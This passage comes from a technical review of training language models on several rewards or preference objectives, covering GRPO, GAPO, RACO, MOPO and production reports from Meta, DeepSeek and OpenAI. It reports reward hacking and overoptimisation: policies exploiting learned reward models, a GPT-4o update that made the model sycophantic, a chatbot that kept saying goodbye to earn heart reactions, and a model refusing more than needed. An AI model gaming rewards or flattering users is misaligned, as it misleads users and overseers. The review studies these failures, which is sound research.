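| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Separate normalisation did best in every case, and GRPO made Llama worse in both languages. Removing the division helped in four of the five cases, although it had ruined the format in the tool-calling experiment. Oddly, with Qwen in Japanese, separate normalisation left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. The improvement must lie in something that neither reward measures well.

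Ichihara and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a policy chose among 50 actions and received three rewards with standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. All three rewards favoured the same actions on average, and the large spread of the first was pure noise. The simulation therefore shows that a noisy reward can slow or prevent improvement on more precise ones even when the objectives do not conflict.

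*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* fine-tunes Mistral-7B with two learned reward models, the helpfulness and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. It keeps these models fixed and varies how PPO combines them. Most of the methods tested change the weights or the gradients during training. One of them, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), searches for an update that improves both objectives at the same rate. The new method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, so the objective with more room to improve does so faster.

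| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Each of the two runs with a single reward model sharply lowered performance on the objective that model did not cover. All the runs that used both models improved on the starting model's helpfulness without lowering its average harmlessness. The three methods at the bottom of the table use the same two reward models, but their harmlessness scores range from 1.83 to 7.92, so how a method combines the rewards strongly affects harmlessness.

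Safe RLHF probably scored low because it only has to keep the average cost below a limit, and Mistral-7B was already close to meeting that limit. The researchers suspect that the weight on harmlessness therefore dropped quickly, and that training then did little to make the policy safer. The test keeps giving points for improvement beyond the limit, which puts a method that stops there at a disadvantage.

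The same work includes ordinary multi-objective RLHF with fixed weights. The plain weighted sum did slightly better than a version of GAPO that accepts weights when the helpfulness weight was 0.2 or 0.8, but usually did worse at 0.4 and 0.6. Both beat averaging the parameters of separately trained models at every trade-off. These comparisons use scores from the reward models that guided the training, so they show that PPO could raise several learned scores at once, but the policies may also have exploited errors in those scores. GPT-4o independently judged some of the other models on 129 ordinary and 83 provocative prompts, and rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

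### Overoptimising several scores

To study overoptimisation, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labels the comparisons, and the researchers train smaller reward models on those labels. They then train the policy on the smaller models and can see when the gold score starts to fall. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), earlier experiments of this kind found that overoptimisation persisted, although larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

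*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) was the first study of overoptimisation with several component rewards. Raising each component reward helped only up to a point, and the location of that point depended strongly on how the components were correlated. Limits found for each reward separately may therefore be too high or too low once the policy trains on all of them.

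Their remedy was to constrain each component by changing the weights during training so that no score went beyond its useful range, which improved the results on their evaluation. This supports Lou and colleagues in one respect, since combining rewards adds a difficulty absent with a single reward. But *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that the original experiments used rule-based rewards. Those experiments show that a sum of imperfect scores can mislead a policy, whether or not a network learned the scores from people.

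Finding the limits can take a lot of compute. To adapt the method to one learned reward model, *Behavior-Supported Regularization* first trained several PPO policies without a KL penalty, plotted their quality against the gold model, and took the most conservative turning point as the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues also proposed a way to search for the limits during a single run.

Using several reward models for the same preference can also help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* combined such models so that an error in one had less effect. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that errors shared by the models can persist.

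*Reward Shaping* instead replaces the raw reward with the probability that the policy's response would beat a reference response, $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The researchers attribute their method's stable training to the fact that this probability is always between 0 and 1. Raising the lead over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so the policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher.

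With several reward models, the same change would keep one of them from dominating just because its rewards have a larger scale. It would also alter the goal by limiting how much a severe harm can count, as loss weighting does in DPO.

Giving up explicit rewards would not solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that optimizing hard for an imperfect score harms true quality in both PPO-based RLHF and direct methods such as DPO, once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model.

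### Why some runs succeeded

Two projects from 2023 had already trained policies on several explicit rewards with good results. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues used separate reward models for irrelevant, inaccurate and incomplete content in long answers. The answers improved in both human and automatic evaluations, and changing the mix of rewards changed the model's behaviour as intended.

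Fine-Grained RLHF gives PPO more precise information than a sum of scores for the whole response. If one sentence is false, the penalty is applied at that sentence. Penalties for an irrelevant opening and a false ending therefore stay separate, which makes the value function easier to learn. Zhou and colleagues later found that MODPO did better than PPO with reward models from this project, so successful training with PPO does not show that it was the best way to use those rewards.

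In the other project, *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new judgements between rounds and retraining the reward and cost models on them. This keeps the scores accurate for the text the policy currently writes, which a single long run against fixed reward models cannot do. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and more harmless. Lou and colleagues' altered dataset was a much less favourable test.

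GRPO can also work with learned scores and no special normalisation. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one small network to rate responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They added the four ratings with equal weights and trained three Qwen2.5 models on prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The reward curves rose without a collapse, and all four ratings improved for every model. The safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 0.62 to 0.82 at 7 billion and from 0.67 to 0.85 at 14 billion.

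These ratings came from the same network that guided the training, so some of the gain could be overoptimisation, especially as there was no KL penalty. A small human test suggests that much of the gain was real. Three annotators compared the 7B model's answers to 100 prompts before and after training, and preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

Li and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted only the combined score. The 0.5B policy then became slightly safer, at 0.72, but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and it refused more often than necessary. They take this as evidence for learning the four ratings separately. If both reward models had predicted perfectly, the policy would have received the same reward, so the difference must come from errors in the reward models or from chance. The effect is small and comes from one experiment,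 but it is in the opposite direction to Lou and colleagues' claim.

This experiment avoided the known problems for several reasons. The network's last layer limited every rating to between 0 and 1, so none could dominate through a much larger scale. Gupta and colleagues' REINFORCE baseline, with similarly scaled rewards, also trained without a reported collapse. The four ratings rarely conflicted, because a polite refusal that offers a safe alternative does fairly well on all of them. Finally, the scores within a group were rarely close to equal, as Li and colleagues noticed, so GRPO seldom divided by a tiny standard deviation.

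## Experiments on direct preference training with conflicting objectives

Direct preference training has no advantages to normalise, but the model still has to learn from labels that contradict each other. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measures this with the preference-pair conflict rate, the share of pairs on which two objectives favour different responses. Developers can compute this rate before training, and it can be high. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that in 40% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness pairs, the preferred response was no better on harmlessness.

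### Good summaries against short ones

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger conflict in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They took 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries, in which annotators had chosen the better summary, and added a second label that always favours the shorter one. The two labels disagree on 60% of the pairs.

The RACO paper compares its method with two others that also need no reward model, training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with each. Loss weighting adds up the DPO losses for the two labels. *AMoPO* (2025) uses generation metrics as implicit rewards, adapts the weights during training and needs no reference model.

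When quality had a weight of 0.2 or 0.8, both baselines generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. On Llama with a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

Loss weighting works poorly because the two objectives' gradients oppose each other on the conflicting pairs. Let $u$ be the average update from the pairs on which the labels agree, and $v$ the average update from the conflicting pairs under the quality label. At the start of training, the quality loss gives an update proportional to $u + v$ and the conciseness loss one proportional to $u - v$. With equal weights, the updates from the conflicting pairs cancel, leaving only $u$. A weight of 0.8 on quality gives $u + 0.6v$. The dot product of $u + v$ and $u - v$ is $\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2$, so the two objectives are in gradient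 conflict whenever $v$ is longer than $u$.

### RACO's clipped update

RACO adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from multi-task learning. The user sets a weight $w_i$ for each objective and a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Each update then has five steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss for each objective on a batch of pairs, and its gradient $g_i$.
2. Add the gradients with the user's weights to get $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Loss weighting would stop here.
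3. Find correction weights $p_i$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, that minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. Moving from $g_0$ in the direction $G_p$ gives the most help to the objective that would improve least, among all updates within a distance of $c\,\|g_0\|$.
4. Wherever $p_i$ is larger than $w_i$, reduce it to $w_i$. This is the clipping.
5. Recompute $G_p$ with the clipped weights, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and step against the result to lower the losses.

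Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8 and the gradient (1, 0), while conciseness has a weight of 0.2 and the gradient (−1.5, 2). If $c$ is 0.4, the weighted gradient is (0.5, 0.4), and the correction weights are 0.63 for quality and 0.37 for conciseness. Clipping reduces the conciseness weight to 0.2. The table shows how fast each objective improves if all three updates have the same length.

| Update | Quality | Conciseness |
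|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Correction without clipping | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correction with clipping | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Without clipping, quality and conciseness improve equally fast, although the user gave quality four times the weight. With clipping, conciseness improves about three times as fast as under the weighted sum, and quality loses little.

Clipping has no effect if step 3 puts all the correction weight on one objective, because step 5 rescales the result. With $c = 0.4$ and user weights of 0.8 and 0.2, step 3 always does this when the two gradients are equally long. Clipping therefore matters mainly when the gradients differ in length. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found its largest benefit at extreme weights, where they expect such imbalances.

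They also proved that any point to which RACO converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Loss weighting targets the same points. RACO's correction shrinks with the weighted gradient and is zero at these points, so its better results must come from the path it takes. For example, it may get further in a limited number of steps or end in a better local solution. Like loss weighting, RACO averages choice probabilities, which limits how much a severe harm can count. The proof assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches.

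### What RACO's results measure

Chen and colleagues tracked each objective on 2,000 held-out pairs with the average of

$$\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the objective favours. On a conflicting pair, the values for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, whatever the policy does. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict, the two averages add up to $0.6 + 0.8a$, where $a$ is the average on the agreeing pairs. A method can raise both averages only by separating the agreeing pairs better. RACO's advantage on this measure is real, but it does not come from resolving the contradictory pairs.

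In a second experiment, two judge models scored finished summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails and four versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3-4B, two of them instruction-tuned. RACO generally gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 also compared the answers and was instructed to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons with the two baselines. With a weight of 0.2, some win rates fell below 50%, to as low as 43%, because the baselines gave up much of their helpfulness to become more harmless. All these percentages are multiples of 1/166, so the test probably had at most 166 questions, and chance could move a win rate by about 8 points either way.

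None of these experiments includes reinforcement learning with explicit rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that reward models add complexity and distort the user's preferences, but they did not test this. They also describe loss weighting as a MODPO baseline, although it lacks MODPO's margin term. They compare ways of combining DPO losses and show that a poor combination can sacrifice one objective for another even without a reward model.

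### Majority and minority preferences

Labels can also conflict because people disagree. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai et al., 2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on synthetic dialogues that express different opinions on global issues. During training, the margin (the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) rose for the most common opinions but stayed negative and kept falling for the least common ones.

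Even a perfectly trained model can have a negative margin for a minority. In this dataset, the chosen opinions follow the shares in a survey and the rejected ones are random. If 60% of people hold opinion A and 10% hold B, A is chosen in six of every seven comparisons between them. The best-fitting implicit reward is therefore ln 6, or 1.79, higher for A than for B, so the margin on the minority's labels is −1.79.

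The effect on the policy is much larger. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, compared with the reference model, so the minority opinion practically disappears. RLHF would lead to the same policy if it used a single explicit reward model with the same fit, so the finding is about using one reward for everyone.

Yao and colleagues' remedy makes the model state an opinion before it writes the response. One part of the loss matches the frequency of the opinions to the survey, and another runs DPO on responses given the stated opinion. This brought the distribution of opinions closer to the target. (They call the method GDPO, but it has nothing to do with Liu and colleagues' GDPO.)

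Later work treats minority preferences in opposite ways. Shirali and colleagues list the suppression of minorities among DPO's drawbacks, along with its link to the Borda count. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which trains image models, treats minority labels as harmful and gives them less weight. Reducing their weight makes sense if the labels are mistakes, but not if they reflect a real difference in taste.

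### Removing the conflicting pairs

If contradictory labels cause the problem, developers could leave out the pairs that have them. Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the same response wins on every objective. They trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness with DPO and then continued training it on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings on several criteria. The table shows the share of harmless responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench and the helpfulness win rate against the model before preference training.

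| Helpfulness data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but achieved only a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. To find better pairs, Xu and colleagues generated eight new responses for each prompt, added the original two, and scored all ten on both objectives. Among the pairs in which one response scored higher on both, they chose the pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. DPO on these pairs gave 84.4% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%.

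The data mattered more than the loss in this experiment. With SPO, 62.7% of responses were harmless after training on the original pairs, only 6 points more than with plain sequential DPO, and 88.1% were harmless after training on the new pairs. However, Xu and colleagues set the weight on helpfulness to 0.9 for both SPO and MODPO, which left little protection for harmlessness.

In a test with HelpSteer2, the new responses also helped when pairs were chosen without the consistency condition. The helpfulness win rate rose from 60.2% to 69.6%, while harmlessness stayed at about 70%. With the condition, harmlessness rose to 84.2% and helpfulness to only 62.9%. The condition therefore protected harmlessness, the earlier objective, but reduced the gain in helpfulness.

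Xu and colleagues then added truthfulness as a third stage. The final share of harmless responses was 52.7% with the original UltraFeedback data throughout and 86.3% with reward-consistent data in both later stages.

### Choosing which labels to collect

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that conflicting pairs are worth keeping. Their method chooses which labels to pay for, one pair and one objective at a time, so an annotator might judge a pair for harmlessness but never for helpfulness.

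Small auxiliary models predict each label's outcome. The method prioritizes labels whose predicted outcome differs most from the policy's current preference and that would move the policy in a direction earlier labels for that objective have not covered.

This rule favours conflicting pairs. Suppose the policy prefers response A with a probability of 0.6, and the predictions are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.4. No change to the policy can close both, because the predictions are 0.7 apart, so at least one gap must be 0.35 or more. If the objectives agree completely, a policy can close every gap. Conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the pairs the method chose from PKU-SafeRLHF.

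Vu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on datasets with two, four and five objectives. Each run used 1,800 labels and RACO's clipped update with equal weights. Their method had the highest average reward in all nine settings, but often by a tiny margin. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 10.72 against 9.37 for random selection on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 69.55 against 69.46 on HelpSteer.

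In Vu and colleagues' experiments, excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' results less directly than it seems to. In Xu and colleagues' sequential training, only the helpfulness label of a conflicting pair entered the second round, so nothing in plain DPO's loss counteracted the damage to harmlessness. Vu and colleagues trained on all objectives together, so labels for one could balance labels for another. For this test, they also report only the average reward, which can rise while one objective gets worse.

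RACO's clipped update combines gradients carefully, but it does not guarantee balance between objectives if the labels are badly chosen. In the same experiments, two rival selection methods used this update to train Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, and both improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness.

### Telling the model which dimensions win

A conflicting preference pair becomes less contradictory if the model's input specifies the conflict. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-to-image diffusion models in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. Each pair of images had a human verdict and four automatic scores, including scores for aesthetic quality and for how well the image matched the prompt.

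During training, the model receives the result on each dimension as an extra input, such as "win" for aesthetics and "lose" for matching the prompt. The loss then favours the more attractive image, or the other one if the input is reversed. The two targets no longer conflict, because they belong to different inputs. When generating an image, the user can ask for "win" on every dimension.

Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equal amounts of data and compared its images with those of the original model. The table shows the average win rate on six automatic measures.

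| Training pairs | DPO | Conditional DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| No conflicts | 78.7% | not tested |
| Conflicts only | 59.0% | 77.0% |

Plain DPO did worst when trained on conflicting pairs, while the conditional version learned a great deal from them. Part of the conditional version's lead comes from extra information, because it used labels from four scorers, while plain DPO on random pairs used only the human verdict. Those four scorers are also among the six evaluation measures. On the other two measures, conditional DPO on random pairs had win rates of 82.9% and 76.7%, compared with 79.2% and 76.6% for plain DPO on conflict-free pairs. Filtering out conflicting pairs therefore did nearly as well on these two measures, but it discarded 82% of the dataset.

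With conditioning alone, an easy dimension still improved while a harder one got worse. The full method also hides some dimensions at random during training. When Jang and colleagues removed this step, the aesthetic win rate rose from 92% to about 96%, while the win rate for matching the prompt dropped from 58% to 49%. They experimented only with images, so they did not test whether a language model would learn as much from conflicting pairs.

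### Minimum levels instead of fixed weights

The method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, called MOPO, changes the objective. It maximises one primary dimension and sets a minimum level for each of the others. It measures every dimension by a response's win rate against typical responses. In the basic version, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\big(p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

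where $p$ is the win rate on the primary dimension, $q_k$ the win rate on secondary dimension $k$, and $\tau$ the strength of the KL penalty. The weights $\lambda_k$ move during training to enforce the minimums, as in *Safe RLHF*. MOPO is therefore still a weighted sum, but it adds win rates instead of rewards, which limits the influence of a severe harm as loss weighting does.

MOPO uses cautious estimates of the secondary win rates, because errors in a finite dataset could make a minimum look satisfied when it is not. At regular intervals, it also resets the minimum to a fraction of the level already reached and replaces the reference model with a recent policy. The researchers found that this made training steadier. Because the reference model changes, the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

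In a toy problem, DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front whether it trained on one objective, on pairs where the objectives agreed, or on a weighted reward. A constrained method came close to the front. This is weaker evidence against weighted sums than it seems. In one of the problem's two versions, the rewards for an action $y$ between 0 and 1 are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log((1+x)/(1+y))$. Both curves bend upwards, so randomly picking either 0 or 1 gives better average rewards than any fixed action in between, and those in-between actions are the ones a weighted sum would skip.

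The experiments with language models are more informative. The table shows normalised scores for Zephyr-7B trained on three objectives.

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |

MOPO clearly beat the two DPO-based methods. But each RLHF run used only one reward, so these runs show what happens when an objective is left out of training and don't test RLHF on all three objectives.

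### Mixing rankings of several responses

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, replace pairs with lists. Each dimension supplies a probability distribution over several responses to a prompt, and the training target is a weighted average of these distributions:

$$p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x)$$

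The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the policy's implicit preferences. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging the target distributions is the same as averaging their losses. The method is therefore loss weighting applied to lists, and conflicting dimensions affect it the same way they affect other forms of loss weighting.

Sun and colleagues draw the weights at random during training and say that users can change them later without retraining. In their equations, however, the policy does not take the weights as an input, so the random weights average out to one fixed mixture.

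With Llama 3.2-1B, average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 43.7% with DPO to 46.2%. Training on lists ranked by helpfulness alone gave 45.6%, so most of the gain came from using lists. None of the benchmarks measures a trade-off between objectives.

### Where explicit scores return

Several of these methods avoid reinforcement learning but still use explicit scores.

| Method | Source of the information on each dimension | Explicit reward models |
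|---|---|---|
| RACO on quality and conciseness | Human labels and summary length | No |
| MOPO | Preference pairs | Not required |
| Listwise mixing | Separate rankings for each dimension | Not required |
| Reward consistency | DPO policies or a published reward model | Optional |
| Choosing which labels to collect | Reward models in place of annotators | In the experiments |
| Conditional DPO on images | A human verdict and four scoring models | Yes |

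Xu and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards directly. Both improved on the original data, but the explicit reward model tended to give better helpfulness. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their scoring models limits how good the result can be. Vu and colleagues' selection rule needs no reward model, but they used the same models to supply labels and to measure the average reward, so errors in those models could inflate the measured gains.

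As in MODPO, the policy trains with a classification loss, and these experiments give no sign that explicit scores on several dimensions destabilise it.

### Preferred responses that lose probability

DPO can also make preferred responses less likely, even with a single objective, because its loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers the log probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15, the difference grows by 10 and the loss falls, but the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely.

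When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of both responses tend to go to zero, and proposes replacing the KL divergence to prevent this.

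The margins in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues cannot reveal this problem, because they also compare only two responses. Reinforcement learning partly protects against it, because the policy samples an unwanted response more often as that response becomes more likely, and the reward model can then give it a low score.

One known cause is that the two responses in a pair are too similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reports that filtering out such pairs can work better than adding a loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability. *LeanPO* (2025), which trains video models, also lists conflicting gradients from different training examples as a cause.

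*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used 64 prompts to test how training on one preference pair affects other responses. An update on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses with a similar meaning. When the model trained on many pairs, updates for one pair also affected related responses in others. The researchers suggest that this interference could lower the probability of preferred responses.

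Training on several objectives could make the interference worse, especially in sequential training, where a response that won in round one may lose in round two. Loss weighting could reduce it. With equal weights, the gradients from a fully conflicting pair cancel at the start, so that pair does not push either response down.

The closest recent evidence is mixed. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) ran DPO on one objective after another and measured the angle between the current objective's gradient and the previous one's. The angle was close to 90 degrees on both HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, so the objectives did not directly oppose each other. Both objectives improved on UltraFeedback, but on HelpSteer2 performance on the earlier attribute fell, whichever attribute was trained first.

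That experiment concerns forgetting, which is a different problem from falling probability. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would track the log probability of preferred responses while changing only the number of objectives.

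## Reports from production systems

Most of the experiments so far trained models with a few billion parameters. Developers have also described how they trained the larger models they released. These reports show that a recipe can work or that a particular failure can happen, but not why, because developers usually change many things at once between versions. Developers also rarely publish the runs they abandoned, so the reports don't show how often a successful recipe fails.

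### Llama 2 and Llama 3

When Meta developed *Llama 2* (2023), it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two sometimes conflict and a single model might not score both well. Each model's training data also included some comparisons for the other dimension. The safety model's data was 90% safety and 10% helpfulness comparisons.

According to the summary in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), Meta then combined the two scores into one reward and whitened it to make training more stable. Whitening gives the combined scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the reward in proportion to the KL penalty but leaves the balance between the two scores unchanged, as GRPO's normalisation of a sum does.

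*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is good evidence for direct preference training at scale, but Meta did not cite instability from having several reward models as a reason for its choice.

DPO needed stabilising too. Meta excluded formatting tokens from the loss and made changes to stop preferred responses from losing probability, the problem found in smaller experiments. It also trained mainly on recent comparisons between responses from its best models at the time, which avoids some disadvantages of old data.

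### DeepSeek's limits on learned rewards

The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses fixed rules to score any answer it can check, because rules are harder to exploit. For other questions, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a learned reward model. Its training data include the reasoning behind each score, to protect against reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward).

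*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers two models with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so summing two rewards did not prevent a large improvement. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline.

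The second model, R1, also needed to be helpful and harmless. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, and a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. DeepSeek then added rewards for format and for keeping to one language to that score.

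In the last reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the learned reward was overoptimised: it kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This run is a reason to limit training on learned rewards, but it does not show that combining them is harmful, because DeepSeek did not vary the number of reward models.

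During the full stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. These gains cannot be credited to the preference rewards alone, because the stage also included rule-based rewards and new prompts.

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, which increasingly mixed languages without it. The reward kept language use consistent and mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar drawback to a reward that limits response length, since performance improved further when DeepSeek removed the limit. Training did not become unstable in either case.

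### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which discusses an update that made one of its models more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

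A weighted sum can fail like this even if training runs smoothly. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and two changes to the reward each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.4 behind, but together they put it 0.2 ahead, and training then makes flattery more likely. This would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

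The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, the training curves or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the longer account but no more specific.

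The account isn't evidence for implicit rewards either, because the ideal policy would have been just as sycophantic if OpenAI had used MODPO with the same rewards and weights. The case does show how hard such a failure can be to detect. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did its tests with a small group of users. Those user tests were a poor independent check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

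### A controlled test at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a similar reward. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart emoji, which users do for about 0.1% of messages. They then fine-tuned three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight of this reward. The helpfulness reward kept a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3.

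| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase in heart reactions and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions.

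The increase in farewells came from a flaw in the reward. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had not finished.

Because the three versions were otherwise trained identically, this comparison is better evidence than the GPT-4o account that a reward based on user reactions can crowd out other goals. It also shows that the damage depends on the reward's weight. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues considered the balance healthy and saw no repeated farewells. They used three explicit reward models and reported no collapse, although their algorithm trained on the best of four sampled responses instead of using PPO or GRPO.

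Each reward model scored only its own set of prompts. This avoided adding scores on different scales for the same response, but it also prevented the helpfulness model from penalising needless farewells on the prompts used for the heart reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, much like the conditional length reward in the GRPO experiments.

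### A reward that spread to other prompts

Assigning rewards by prompt does not keep their effects separate, because every prompt trains the same network. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Answers written in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers.

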